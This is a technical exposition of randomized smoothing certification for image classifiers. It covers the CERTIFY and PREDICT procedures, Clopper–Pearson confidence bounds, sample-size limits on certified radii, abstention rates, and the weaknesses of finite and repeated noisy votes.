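If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate can apply to the attacker's label. Say g correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign with a certified radius of 0.5, and an attacker finds a version at a distance of 0.8 that g labels "yield". The altered image can have a certified radius of at most 0.3, because a larger ball would overlap the one around the original, and g cannot give the same image two labels. Within that radius, the certificate guarantees that no further change will turn "yield" back into "stop". Cullen and colleagues accept that altered images may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie near a boundary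 between classes, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. An attacker who can move further from the original can also look for a point with a larger radius.

The certificate helps if there is a known limit on how far the attacker can move an image. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the received image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker can change images by at most 0.4, the unseen original lies inside the certified ball. This means g would have given the original the same label, and any attack made no difference. Cullen and colleagues concede this for an attacker with such a limit. But the limit is an assumption about the attacker that the certificate does not justify, and the shared label may be wrong for the original too.

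They add that certificates can even help an attacker, because someone who can see the certified radius knows not to search inside it and can concentrate on the region beyond. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Researchers judge a smoothed classifier by its certified accuracy, the measure in the table above, which counts a certified input only if its label is correct. The constant classifier would score badly on this measure. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, it would certify every image but score about 0.1%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states that certified accuracy penalises both wrong labels and abstentions. The same paper's measure of resistance to actual attacks covers only samples that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. This is one reason it is between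 91% and 100%, while certified accuracy is between 59% and 82%.

Cullen and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that academic tests presume knowledge of the true class. They are concerned with deployment, where nobody has labelled the incoming image. A user there cannot tell a correct certificate from an incorrect one, and certified accuracy does not help, because it is an average over a labelled test set. Wrong answers are common. When Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet test images with 10,000 noisy copies per image at σ = 0.25, it returned g's own answer for 30% of the images when that answer was wrong.

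Cullen and colleagues also accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make people neglect other security measures, and they warn of "security theatre". They offer no study of how users respond to certificates, so this expectation remains a judgement. Their mathematical point doesn't depend on that prediction and is compatible with Theorem 1, which does not involve the correct label.

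## The sampling that sets the confidence level

Theorem 1 converts p_A into a radius. There is a formula for p_A when the classifier is linear, but the decision regions of a neural network are too intricate for one. Numerical integration is also impractical, because a grid with just two points along each of the 150,528 coordinates of a 224 by 224 colour image would have more than 10^45,000 points.

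Each noisy copy either receives a given label or doesn't, so running f on one copy is like tossing a biased coin that lands heads with that label's probability, p. The number of heads in n independent tosses follows a Binomial(n, p) distribution, regardless of the network's complexity or the number of pixels in the image. Estimating p_A is therefore the same problem as estimating a coin's bias, and the certificate's confidence level comes entirely from this estimate.

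### CERTIFY, line by line

CERTIFY takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and the failure probability α. Unless they state otherwise, Cohen and colleagues use n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x (the selection sample) and count the labels.
2. Take the most common label as the candidate class, ĉ_A.
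3. Run f on n new noisy copies (the estimation sample) and count how many receive the label ĉ_A. Call this count k.
4. Calculate from k, n and α a lower confidence bound, p_low, on the probability that f returns ĉ_A on a noisy copy. The method of calculation must ensure that p_low exceeds the true probability in at most a share α of all possible samples.
5. If p_low is above one half, return ĉ_A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

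Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that "hummingbird" gets the most votes in the selection sample. If it then gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes in the estimation sample, p_low is 0.9890 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.290 ≈ 1.145. If p_A is exactly 0.99, Theorem 1 would give a radius of 1.163, so the uncertainty about p_A reduces the radius by less than 2%.

To avoid an abstention, the candidate class needs about 50,490 votes with 100,000 samples, or 66 with 100 samples. CERTIFY also abstains when g's class is far ahead of every rival but has less than half of the votes, because it allows for the possibility that a single runner-up has all the remaining probability. An abstention therefore doesn't show that g is easy to fool at x.

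Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much the certified radius shrinks under the assumption that all the remaining probability goes to a single runner-up. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 1, bounding p_A and p_B separately, with α divided between the two bounds, raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. The remaining probability therefore did not always go to a single runner-up for this classifier.

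### Why the class and its probability come from separate samples

The candidate class is chosen by a vote, which a class can win partly by luck. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier assigns almost exactly half of all possible noisy copies to each. In a sample of n copies, each class has a chance of up to α of getting enough extra votes to push the lower bound on its probability above one half. A procedure that used the same votes to pick the leading class and bound its probability would issue a certificate whichever class got lucky, so its failure probability could reach 2α.

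CERTIFY chooses the candidate class before drawing the estimation sample. It can then issue a false certificate only if that one class is predicted unusually often in the sample by chance, so the probability of an error is at most α.

The selection sample can pick the wrong class. If p_A is 0.6 and a single rival has the other 0.4, the rival wins a vote among 100 copies about 2% of the time. But a class other than g's cannot have a probability above one half, because g's class has at least as much and the two sum to at most one. A correct lower bound on the wrong class's probability is therefore also at most one half, so CERTIFY abstains. CERTIFY can return the wrong class only if the estimation sample produces a bound that is too high, which happens with probability at most α.

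With a wrong guess, the input therefore misses out on a certificate it could have had, which in this example would have a radius of about 0.24σ. The guarantee holds for any n₀, and would hold even if CERTIFY chose the candidate class at random, although it would then abstain most of the time. Cohen and colleagues found that a small n₀ is enough in practice because f usually gives most noisy copies the same label.

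### The Clopper–Pearson bound

For the lower bound, Cohen and colleagues followed PixelDP in using a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, a year after the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The method considers every possible probability p and discards those that are too small to explain the observed count. For each p, it calculates the probability of getting k or more votes out of n:

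P( Binomial(n, p) ≥ k ).

This probability rises with p. If it is α or less, a class with probability p would very rarely receive so many votes, and the method discards that p. The bound p_low is the point where the discarded values end. For any k above zero, it is the solution of

P( Binomial(n, p_low) ≥ k ) = α.

Let p be the true probability. The bound can exceed p only if the method has discarded p, which happens only when the count reaches k*, the smallest k for which P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) is at most α. The bound is therefore too high in at most a share α of samples. This argument is exact for every n and p. It does not rely on the normal approximation to the binomial, which is poor when p is close to one, as it must be for large radii.

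CERTIFY needs only a lower bound on p_A, because a radius is too large only if the estimate is too high. Standard statistical software returns a two-sided interval, with the permitted error split equally between its ends. Cohen and colleagues therefore request an interval with an error of 2α and keep only its lower end.

If all n copies receive the candidate label, then k = n and the equation simplifies to p_low^n = α, so

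p_low = α^(1/n).

If all n = 100 votes go to one class and α = 0.001, the lower confidence bound on that class's probability is 0.933. A class with that probability would win all 100 votes in one run out of a thousand, so a unanimous vote can't rule that value out. The certified radius at this bound is 1.50σ.

If one copy out of 100 receives another label, the equation becomes

p_low^100 + 100 × p_low^99 × (1 − p_low) = 0.001.

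Its solution is 0.911, which gives a radius of 1.35σ. A single dissenting vote has removed a tenth of the radius.

### The largest radius a sample can certify

Since no vote can be better than unanimous, CERTIFY can never return a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The following table gives this limit for α = 0.001, and the radius when 99% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies (n) | p_low if all agree | Radius if all agree | p_low if 99% agree | Radius if 99% agree |
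|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 91.1% | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 97.6% | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 98.7% | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 98.9% | 2.29σ |

The limit applies even if f returns the same class for every input, in which case g's true radius is infinite. It also rises slowly with n. For large n, α^(1/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n, which is about 1 − 6.9/n when α = 0.001. Using ten times as many copies therefore shrinks the gap between α^(1/n) and 1 by a factor of about ten. But the tails of a Gaussian thin out so quickly that this adds only 0.6σ to 1.0σ to the radius in the table.

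Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence would require about 10⁵ samples. Their formula gives about 218,000, so their figure is right only to an order of magnitude. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million. At α = 0.001, the smallest sample that can produce a certificate is ten copies, all classified the same way, and the certified radius is then only 0.003σ.

The limit on the certified radius makes certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero in published results. At σ = 0.5 and n = 100,000, the limit is 1.91. In Cohen and colleagues' detailed ImageNet results for this noise level, 29% of the images were certified correctly at a radius of 1.5, and none at 2.0. The zero is due to the sample size and would appear however robust g was. A summary elsewhere in the paper lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy. This must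 be a slip, since no image could have been certified at that radius, and the detailed results give the 19% for σ = 1.0.

*Double Down on Defense*, which describes a 2026 image-matching system, still follows the five steps above, with 100 copies for selection and 5,000 for estimation. With σ = 0.10 and α = 0.001, using 5,000 copies limits the radius to 0.2993.

The paper tests eight ways of computing image fingerprints, each on 300 pairs of matching images, and reports an average certified radius of 0.2993 for seven of them and 0.2987 for the eighth. The average for the seven equals the maximum to four decimal places, so practically every pair received a unanimous vote. The reported radius of "approximately 0.3" therefore follows from the choice of σ, α and n, and using 100,000 copies could have raised it to as much as 0.381. The paper also credits a second defence, which slightly alters images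 before publication, with raising the average radius from 0.252 to 0.299. Since 0.299 is the maximum, the actual improvement could be larger.

### Proposition 2 and what 1 − α is over

Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier f, noise level σ and input x. With probability at least 1 − α over the randomness in CERTIFY, the following statement is true: if CERTIFY returns a class ĉ_A and a radius R, then g(x + δ) = ĉ_A for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < R. In other words,

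P( CERTIFY returns some ĉ_A and R, and g(x + δ) ≠ ĉ_A for some ‖δ‖ < R ) ≤ α.

The proof combines the two layers of probability. Once the selection sample has fixed the candidate, the Clopper–Pearson bound is at or below the candidate's true probability with probability at least 1 − α over the estimation sample. Whenever the bound is correct and above one half, Theorem 1 applies with p_low in place of p_A and 1 − p_low in place of p_B, so the certificate holds with no further chance of error.

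Proposition 2 implies that if we ran CERTIFY a million times on the same photograph, with α = 0.001 and new noise each time, on average at most 1,000 runs would return a false certificate.

The probability is over the noise that CERTIFY draws for a fixed input x, not over the data or the attacker's perturbations. The proposition therefore applies equally to a typical photograph, an image of pure static, and an image that an attacker prepared before CERTIFY drew its noise.

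The confidence level 1 − α, here 99.9%, describes how reliable CERTIFY is over repeated runs, not the probability that a particular certificate is true. Once CERTIFY has returned a class and a radius, the statement about g is either true or false. Voráček makes the same point about confidence intervals in general, which give no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed. To assign a probability to one certificate, someone would also need to assume how likely each value of p_A was before sampling.

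Suppose f is a two-class linear classifier and x lies so close to its boundary that p_A differs from 0.5 only in the tenth decimal place. CERTIFY then abstains in at least about 99.9% of runs. In the rest, it returns either the wrong class or a radius larger than the distance to the boundary, so practically every certificate it issues for this input is false. Proposition 2 still holds because it bounds the probability of a false certificate over all runs, including those that abstain.

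For most inputs, the actual failure rate is well below α. If p_A is greater than α^(1/n), even a unanimous vote gives a bound below p_A, so CERTIFY can't issue a false certificate. With the default settings, this applies to every input with p_A above 99.9931%. A bound that is too high also doesn't always make the certificate false, because g's true radius is often larger than the one Theorem 1 gives.

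False certificates also tend to overstate the radius only slightly. For a linear classifier with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the true radius is exactly the 1.163 given by Theorem 1. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY returns a radius above 1.163 in at most one run in a thousand, and above 1.17 in fewer than one run in 50,000.

### Settings that change g and settings that change only the estimate

The definition of g contains f and σ but not α, n₀ or n. Changing α or n therefore changes the smoothed classifier's reported radius but not its true radius. If 99% of the noisy copies agree, going from 100 copies to 100,000 raises the reported radius from 1.35σ to 2.29σ without making any image harder to attack, because the larger sample only certifies more of the robustness g already had. The certificate from 100 copies covers a smaller distance but is just as reliable, since Proposition 2 holds for every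 n.

Making α smaller reduces the certified radius only slightly, because the bound depends on α mainly through ln(1/α). When the top class gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ. For a unanimous vote, the radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues varied α for an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it.

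Changing σ changes g itself and can change the class it returns. In the three-class example from the previous section, g returned the class with score x at x = 0.1 when σ was 1. With σ = 0.1, about 97.7% of noisy copies fall between −0.3 and 0.3, where the middle class wins, so g returns the middle class. The top-class probability and the true radius also change, and CERTIFY has to start again with new samples.

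### A bound that uses the whole error allowance

The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative because votes come in whole numbers. A sample of n copies has only n + 1 possible counts, so it gives only n + 1 possible bounds. The error rate equals α for at most n + 1 values of p and is lower for all others.

Voráček illustrates this with two copies and α = 0.05. The lower bound is 0, 0.025 or 0.224, depending on whether zero, one or two copies receive the label. If the true probability is 0.5, all three bounds are below it, so the error rate is zero, although the method permits up to 5%.

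Voráček removes this slack with a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The randomized bound is the point above which p satisfies

P( Binomial(n, p) > k ) + W × P( Binomial(n, p) = k ) > α.

The bound equals the ordinary bound for k votes when W is 1, and rises towards the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes as W falls towards 0. In the example with two copies, the bound after two votes is √(0.05/W), which exceeds the true value of 0.5 whenever W is below 0.2. Both copies receive the label with probability 0.25, so the error rate is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, exactly the permitted rate.

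Voráček proves that the randomized bound's coverage, the probability that the bound does not exceed the true probability p, is exactly 1 − α for every p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also shows that no other valid bound is better at ruling out values below p. The randomized bound is never lower than the ordinary one, and the gain is greatest when p is near one, where the ordinary bound limits the radius.

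The method behind this gain can also give very different radii for two runs with identical votes, because the radius depends on W, which has nothing to do with the network. After a unanimous vote among 100,000 copies at α = 0.001, the radius is 3.84σ if W is 0.5 and 4.07σ if W is 0.01. If W is 0.001 or less, the bound is one and the radius is infinite. The guarantee over repeated runs is valid, but a single radius becomes even harder to interpret. *Double Down on Defense* and *RRISE* still use the ordinary bound.

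### What 100,000 copies cost

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on a single graphics card to certify each CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network, and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image with a ResNet-50. Almost all of this time goes into the estimation sample, since the selection sample uses only 100 of the 100,100 network runs. *RRISE* calculates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at 110 seconds each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, which at that rate takes about 15 hours for each noise level.

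A developer can reduce the computing time by accepting smaller radii. With 10,000 copies, an ImageNet image would have taken about 11 seconds, and the largest possible radius would have fallen from 3.81σ to 3.20σ. To study this trade-off, Cohen and colleagues kept the vote shares from 100,000 copies and recalculated the Clopper–Pearson bound for larger and smaller values of n, instead of running the network again for each sample size.

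Voráček argues that a fixed 100,000 copies is often far more than necessary. If a probability is really 0.5, for example, testing whether it is above or below 0.4 with 1,000 copies has only about a two-in-a-billion chance of giving the wrong answer. This motivates procedures that stop sampling early. A system that needs only g's class, and no radius, can use PREDICT, which also works with much smaller samples.

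## How a deployed smoothed classifier votes and abstains

A running system cannot evaluate g, so for each incoming image it draws new noise, runs f on the noisy copies and reports the result of a vote among f's outputs. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls g the "ideal" smoothed classifier and treats the finite majority vote as a practical approximation to it. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) argues that the certificate applies to a classifier that "does not exist in practice", while the deployed vote is a random function whose answer can change from one call to the next.

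For most images the difference hardly matters. If f gives 99% of all noisy copies the same label, a vote among 100 copies will practically never go the other way. But if the two leading classes have nearly equal probabilities, the winner of a small vote is nearly random, and an attacker can search for such images. PREDICT, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues, abstains when the vote is too close.

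### PREDICT and its test

PREDICT takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, a number of copies n and a failure probability α. It works in four steps:

1. Run f on n noisy copies of x and count the labels.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Calculate the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as n_A to n_B.
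4. If this probability is α or less, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 is a two-sided binomial test. If the two classes were equally likely, each vote for one of them would be like the toss of a fair coin, so a very uneven split is evidence that the leader really is ahead. When n_A is larger than n_B, the probability in step 3 is

2 × P( Binomial(n_A + n_B, ½) ≥ n_A ).

With two classes, 100 copies and α = 0.001, a 67 to 33 vote gives a p-value of 0.0009, so PREDICT returns the leading class. A 66 to 34 vote gives a p-value of 0.0018, so PREDICT abstains. The leading class therefore needs at least 67 of 100 votes, about 55% of 1,000 votes, or about 52% of 10,000.

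The factor of two is needed because PREDICT picks the leading class and tests its lead on the same votes. CERTIFY uses separate samples for the two steps, so it can accept 66 votes out of 100 where PREDICT requires 67, and a unanimous vote of ten copies where PREDICT requires eleven.

With more than two classes, PREDICT ignores every vote outside the top two. Suppose "hummingbird" gets 40 votes, another bird gets 10, and the other 50 are scattered over many classes. The chance that 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 10 is only about 2 in 100,000, so PREDICT returns "hummingbird". CERTIFY would abstain on the same votes because the leading class has less than half of all 100.

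Comparing only the top two classes isn't obviously valid, because the same votes determine which two classes to compare. Cohen and colleagues rely on a 2019 result by Hung and Fithian, which shows that the simple coin test is enough to identify the most probable category in a sample of this kind.

### Proposition 1

The guarantee for PREDICT is Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues. For any base classifier f, noise level σ and input x,

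P( PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) ) ≤ α.

The probability is over the noise that PREDICT draws for this one prediction. PREDICT returns a wrong class only if a class other than g's leads in the sample and the lead is large enough to pass the test. The probability of an error is therefore the probability that a wrong class leads, multiplied by the probability that it passes the test given that it leads. Hung and Fithian's result limits the second factor to α, and the first is at most one, so the probability of an error is at most α.

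Because the proof doesn't use the first factor, the actual error rate is usually far below α. With two classes and 100 copies, the rate can't exceed 0.044%, and it gets that high only when the classes are nearly tied. If g's class has a probability of 0.55 and its rival 0.45, the rival gets 67 or more votes only about once in 130,000 predictions.

Proposition 1 doesn't limit how often PREDICT abstains. Salman and colleagues overlook this when they say that α = 0.001 limits the chance that PREDICT does not return the most probable class to 0.1%. PREDICT also doesn't return that class when it abstains, and for some inputs it abstains almost every time.

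The proposition compares PREDICT with g, not with the true label, so a vote that returns g's mistake counts as a success. It also does not cover perturbations, so for an attacked image we must apply it to x + δ, the image the system receives. If x has a correct certificate of radius R and δ is shorter than R, then g(x + δ) = g(x), and a fresh vote on x + δ returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

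### How often PREDICT abstains

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet test images with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. They couldn't evaluate g, so they used the most common class among 100,000 noisy copies of each image instead.

| Noisy copies (n) | Correct label | Wrong label, the same as g's | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

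One sentence in the paper's appendix gives an abstention rate of 4% for 10,000 copies, but the table and the main text both give 1%. The rate at which PREDICT returned a class other than g's rounds to zero in every row of the table, which is consistent with the 0.1% limit in Proposition 1.

Going from 100 copies to 10,000 turned abstentions into answers for about 11% of the images. The share of correct answers rose by only 4 percentage points, while the share of wrong ones rose by 7, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that using only 100 copies loses little accuracy. An abstention on an ordinary image is also a useful warning, since g was wrong on about two thirds of the images where voting with 100 copies led to an abstention, but on less than a third of the whole test set.

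On their hardware, a prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000.

CERTIFY abstains for a different reason. Salman and colleagues measured its abstention rate for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, choosing for each radius the classifier with the best certified accuracy. The rate was 8% for a radius of 0.25, 15.2% for 0.5 and 29.5% for 1.0 and above. Salman and colleagues' own classifiers abstained less, at 1.7% for a radius of 0.25 and 13.2% for 2.0.

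These rates are high even though each certificate used 100,000 copies. With that many copies, CERTIFY needs only 50.5% of the votes, so nearly all its abstentions must come from images on which no class has a clear majority. More sampling would not help with most of these images. PREDICT could classify many of them from the same votes, because it needs only a clear lead over the runner-up. Salman and colleagues also note that PREDICT tends to abstain less often than CERTIFY.

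| | PREDICT | CERTIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A class | A class and a radius |
| Condition for answering | The leader is clearly ahead of the runner-up | The candidate clearly has more than half of the probability |
| Usual reason for abstaining | A close vote for first place, or too few copies | No majority, or too few copies |
| An error occurs when | The class is not g's | g's answer changes somewhere within the radius |

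### Forcing an abstention inside the certified radius

PREDICT rarely abstains on ordinary images, but Cohen and colleagues concede that an attacker can craft images that make it abstain at a high rate. The certified radius only guarantees that g's class stays the most probable one. Just inside the edge of that radius, the class may have barely more than half of the probability, and a finite vote can't reliably detect such a small lead.

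In the worked example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.163. The next table gives the chance that PREDICT returns g's class at each distance, for α = 0.001 and three sample sizes. It assumes the top-class probability is the lowest that the half-space formula allows at that distance.

| Distance from x | Lowest possible top-class probability | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
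|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 79.6% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.00 | 62.8% | 22% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.10 | 55.0% | 1% | 44% | over 99.9% |
| 1.15 | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11% |

All five distances are inside the certified radius, and g returns the same class at each. But a system that votes with 100 copies starts to abstain often well before the edge. At the edge, where both classes have probability one half, it abstains 99.9% of the time.

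These figures describe the worst case, and they are exact for a two-class linear classifier when the perturbation points straight at the boundary. Another network may keep a higher top-class probability at the same distance, and PREDICT would then answer more often. But the certificate guarantees only what holds in the worst case, where PREDICT may abstain.

Inside a true certified radius, an attacker can cause many abstentions but very few wrong labels. The harm depends on what the system does after an abstention. If a person reviews the image, the attack causes some delay, but if a content filter lets through every image it can't label, an abstention helps the attacker as much as a wrong label would.

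### A shorter radius that covers the vote

Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy but do not work it out. One could certify the shorter distance within which the top class stays ahead by some margin, instead of the distance within which it stays ahead at all. Theorem 1 and its proof already contain the necessary mathematics.

Let q be the top-class probability that we want to guarantee at the perturbed input. According to the Lipschitz version of the result, Φ⁻¹ of the top-class probability falls by at most one for every distance σ that the input moves. It starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), so it can't fall below Φ⁻¹(q) within the distance

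R_q = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Setting q to 0.5 gives the ordinary certified radius, since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. A larger q shortens the radius by σΦ⁻¹(q), regardless of p_A.

For votes among 100 copies, q = 0.8 is a reasonable choice. A class with probability 0.8 wins 80 votes on average and gets fewer than 67 with probability below 0.001, so PREDICT almost always answers. The radius shrinks by 0.84σ, since Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, it falls from 1.16 to 0.74.

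Larger votes need a smaller margin. Each value of q in the next table keeps abstentions below one in a thousand.

| Noisy copies per prediction | Top-class probability to guarantee (q) | Reduction in radius | Radius for σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.84σ | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.28σ | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.10σ | 1.11 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies cuts the loss to about a third. No finite number removes it, because the lead is always too small for the vote to detect in some thin shell just inside the edge.

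The margin is most limiting for images with small certificates. With q = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, an image whose ordinary radius is less than 0.42 gets no margin radius, even though g is provably stable around it. To cover these images, a designer has to vote with more copies.

In practice, p_low replaces p_A, as in CERTIFY. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the ordinary radius is 1.145 and the margin radius for q = 0.8 is 0.72. The certification sample has failure probability α, and each later vote has its own small chance of abstaining or returning the wrong class.

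### Repeated queries

A deployed smoothed classifier can give different answers to the same image because each call votes over new random noise samples. When the vote is close to the threshold for abstaining, PREDICT may abstain on one call and return a class on the next. An attacker who can submit the same image many times needs only one call in which the noise produces the answer they want.

Proposition 1 limits the chance of a wrong class to α per attempt, and the attempts are independent if each vote uses fresh noise. After N attempts, the chance of at least one wrong answer can be as high as 1 − (1 − α)^N. With α = 0.001, this limit passes 50% after 693 attempts and reaches 63% after 1,000. For two classes and 100 copies, the actual rate is at most 0.044% per attempt, so a 50% chance of at least one wrong answer takes at least about 1,600 attempts.

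A system that redraws the noise after each abstention until one class passes the test would also lose the protection of Proposition 1, because the failure probability α is a share of all calls to PREDICT, including those that abstain, and not a share of the answers. At a distance of 1.15 in the worked example, PREDICT with 100 copies answers only about once in a thousand calls, and in the worst case almost one in five of those answers is wrong, rising to half right at the edge.

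An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to fool a majority vote that never abstains than to fool PREDICT. Suppose the attacker moves the image in the worked example by 1.02, which is well inside the certified radius of 1.163. In the worst case, this lowers the top class's probability to 0.61. A majority vote among 100 copies would then go to the rival in about 1% of calls, so 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one wrong answer. PREDICT would return the rival in fewer than one call in 50 million, but it would achieve this by abstaining on about 87% of calls.

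*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each call, the probability that it is right N times in a row is p^N. Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker if the classifier always gives the same answer for the same image.

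They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a base classifier trained on noisy images. For each test image they ran f on 100,000 noisy copies, divided the labels into groups of n, and took the most common label in each group as one prediction. They used these predictions to estimate the probability that a single vote is wrong. They then compared this version, which draws fresh noise for every prediction, with one that reuses the same n noise patterns. The attacker in this experiment only submits the same image repeatedly. At every n they tried, up to 100, the version with fresh noise was less robust, and its accuracy kept falling as the number of attempts grew.

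Their votes had no abstention rule, so the results show the weakness of a plain majority vote more than that of PREDICT. The comparison also counts an image as lost after a single wrong answer. That is a fair standard for an upload filter that an attacker can query repeatedly, but not for a system that classifies each image once. The repeatable version is also better only on average over images. On some images the fixed noise will give the wrong answer, and the system will get those images wrong every time.

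A designer can limit the damage by restricting repeated queries or by choosing a smaller α, though a smaller α makes the classifier abstain more often. With two classes and 100 copies, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the number of votes required from 67 to 75. A class with a probability of 0.8 almost always gets 67 votes, but it falls short of 75 about 9% of the time.

### Voting with a single copy

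The random system that takes the least compute adds noise to the image once, runs f once and returns the label. This is a vote with n = 1, and PREDICT would always abstain on it, because one vote isn't enough evidence that any class is ahead.

Theorem 1 does not guarantee which label such a system returns, but the half-space formula limits how far the certified label's probability can fall. In the worked example, that probability starts at 0.99 and may be barely above one half just inside the certified radius of 1.163, so the system could be wrong on nearly half of its calls there.

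Repeated queries are especially effective here because, even without any perturbation, a system with a 1% error rate per call has a 50% chance of giving at least one wrong answer within 69 calls. PREDICT's larger votes turn a modest lead in probability into an almost certain win, which a single noisy copy can't do.

### Fixing the noise

The system can make its answers repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random draws. It then adds the same n noise patterns, ε₁ to εₙ, to every image, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image twice. Lucas and colleagues call this Deterministic Smoothing.

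The resulting classifier is deterministic, but it differs from g because its output depends on f at only n points around the input, while g's output depends on the whole noise distribution. Theorem 1 is about g and doesn't apply to a vote over a fixed list of noise patterns.

A vote with fixed noise can disagree with g even within the certified radius. Suppose a photograph x of a hummingbird has a certified radius of 1.163, the perturbation δ has length 0.5, and the vote always uses the same 100 noise patterns, ε₁ to ε₁₀₀. Suppose also that we change f to return "toaster" in a tiny ball around each point from x + δ + ε₁ to x + δ + ε₁₀₀. As in the earlier "toaster" example, the change is too small to affect p_A or the certificate, and g still returns "hummingbird" at x + δ. But the vote with fixed noise is unanimous for "toaster", and the test in PREDICT would accept that result. A vote with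 fresh noise would almost certainly return "hummingbird".

Trained networks have many points where a small change produces a wrong label, even though nobody designed those points around a particular seed. Normally, an attacker has to choose x + δ before the system draws its noise. An attacker who knows the seed knows the noise patterns in advance and can look for a single δ that works against all of them at once.

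If the designer draws the seed at random and keeps it secret, Proposition 1 still holds for any image chosen without information about the seed, with the probability taken over that one draw. But every answer the system gives reveals a little about its fixed noise, and an attacker can use earlier answers to choose the next image. Proposition 1 doesn't cover images chosen this way. Calculating the seed from the image wouldn't solve the problem either, because an attacker could change one pixel slightly to get new noise patterns and try again.

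Lucas and colleagues tested whether fixed noise makes a smoothed classifier easier to attack. They gave the attacker full access to the network and measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with fixed noise and with fresh noise. The two versions were almost equally robust when the classifier used about five or more noisy copies of each image. The researchers conclude that the protection comes from combining many predictions around the image, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

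This finding is plausible for larger votes, where any two lists of noise patterns give similar results for most images. But the experiment used Cohen and colleagues' original attack, which has a flawed objective, so a stronger attack might reveal a larger difference between the two versions. Accuracy under attack is also not a certificate for either version.

The same paper reports that fixing the noise did reduce the accuracy of DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and then classifies the result. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three were enough to match the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remained without randomness, but a loss of 21 percentage points is a reason for caution with very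 small votes.

### Attacks on finite votes

Maho and colleagues studied how well the finite vote defends against an attacker who sees only the returned labels. Because a random classifier has no sharp boundary between right and wrong answers, they first redefined adversarial examples. They call an altered image adversarial at level P if the deployed vote on it differs from g's answer to the original image with probability at least P.

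An attacker who wants to succeed on most calls must move the image beyond the point where g changes its answer. With 100 copies and a level of 80%, the extra distance is at least about a tenth of σ. Maho and colleagues conclude that the certified radius is even more conservative for a deployed vote than for g. This is true for attackers who need reliable success, but an attacker who accepts a 1% success rate and can try again may need to move the image less than the certified radius, as in the plain majority vote example above.

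Their experiment used 200 images from the ImageNet validation set, a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, and three existing attacks with up to 2,000 queries each. Smoothing the ordinary network lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points at σ = 0.05 and by 12 at σ = 0.15. A network retrained on noisy images at σ = 0.25 also lost about 12 points.

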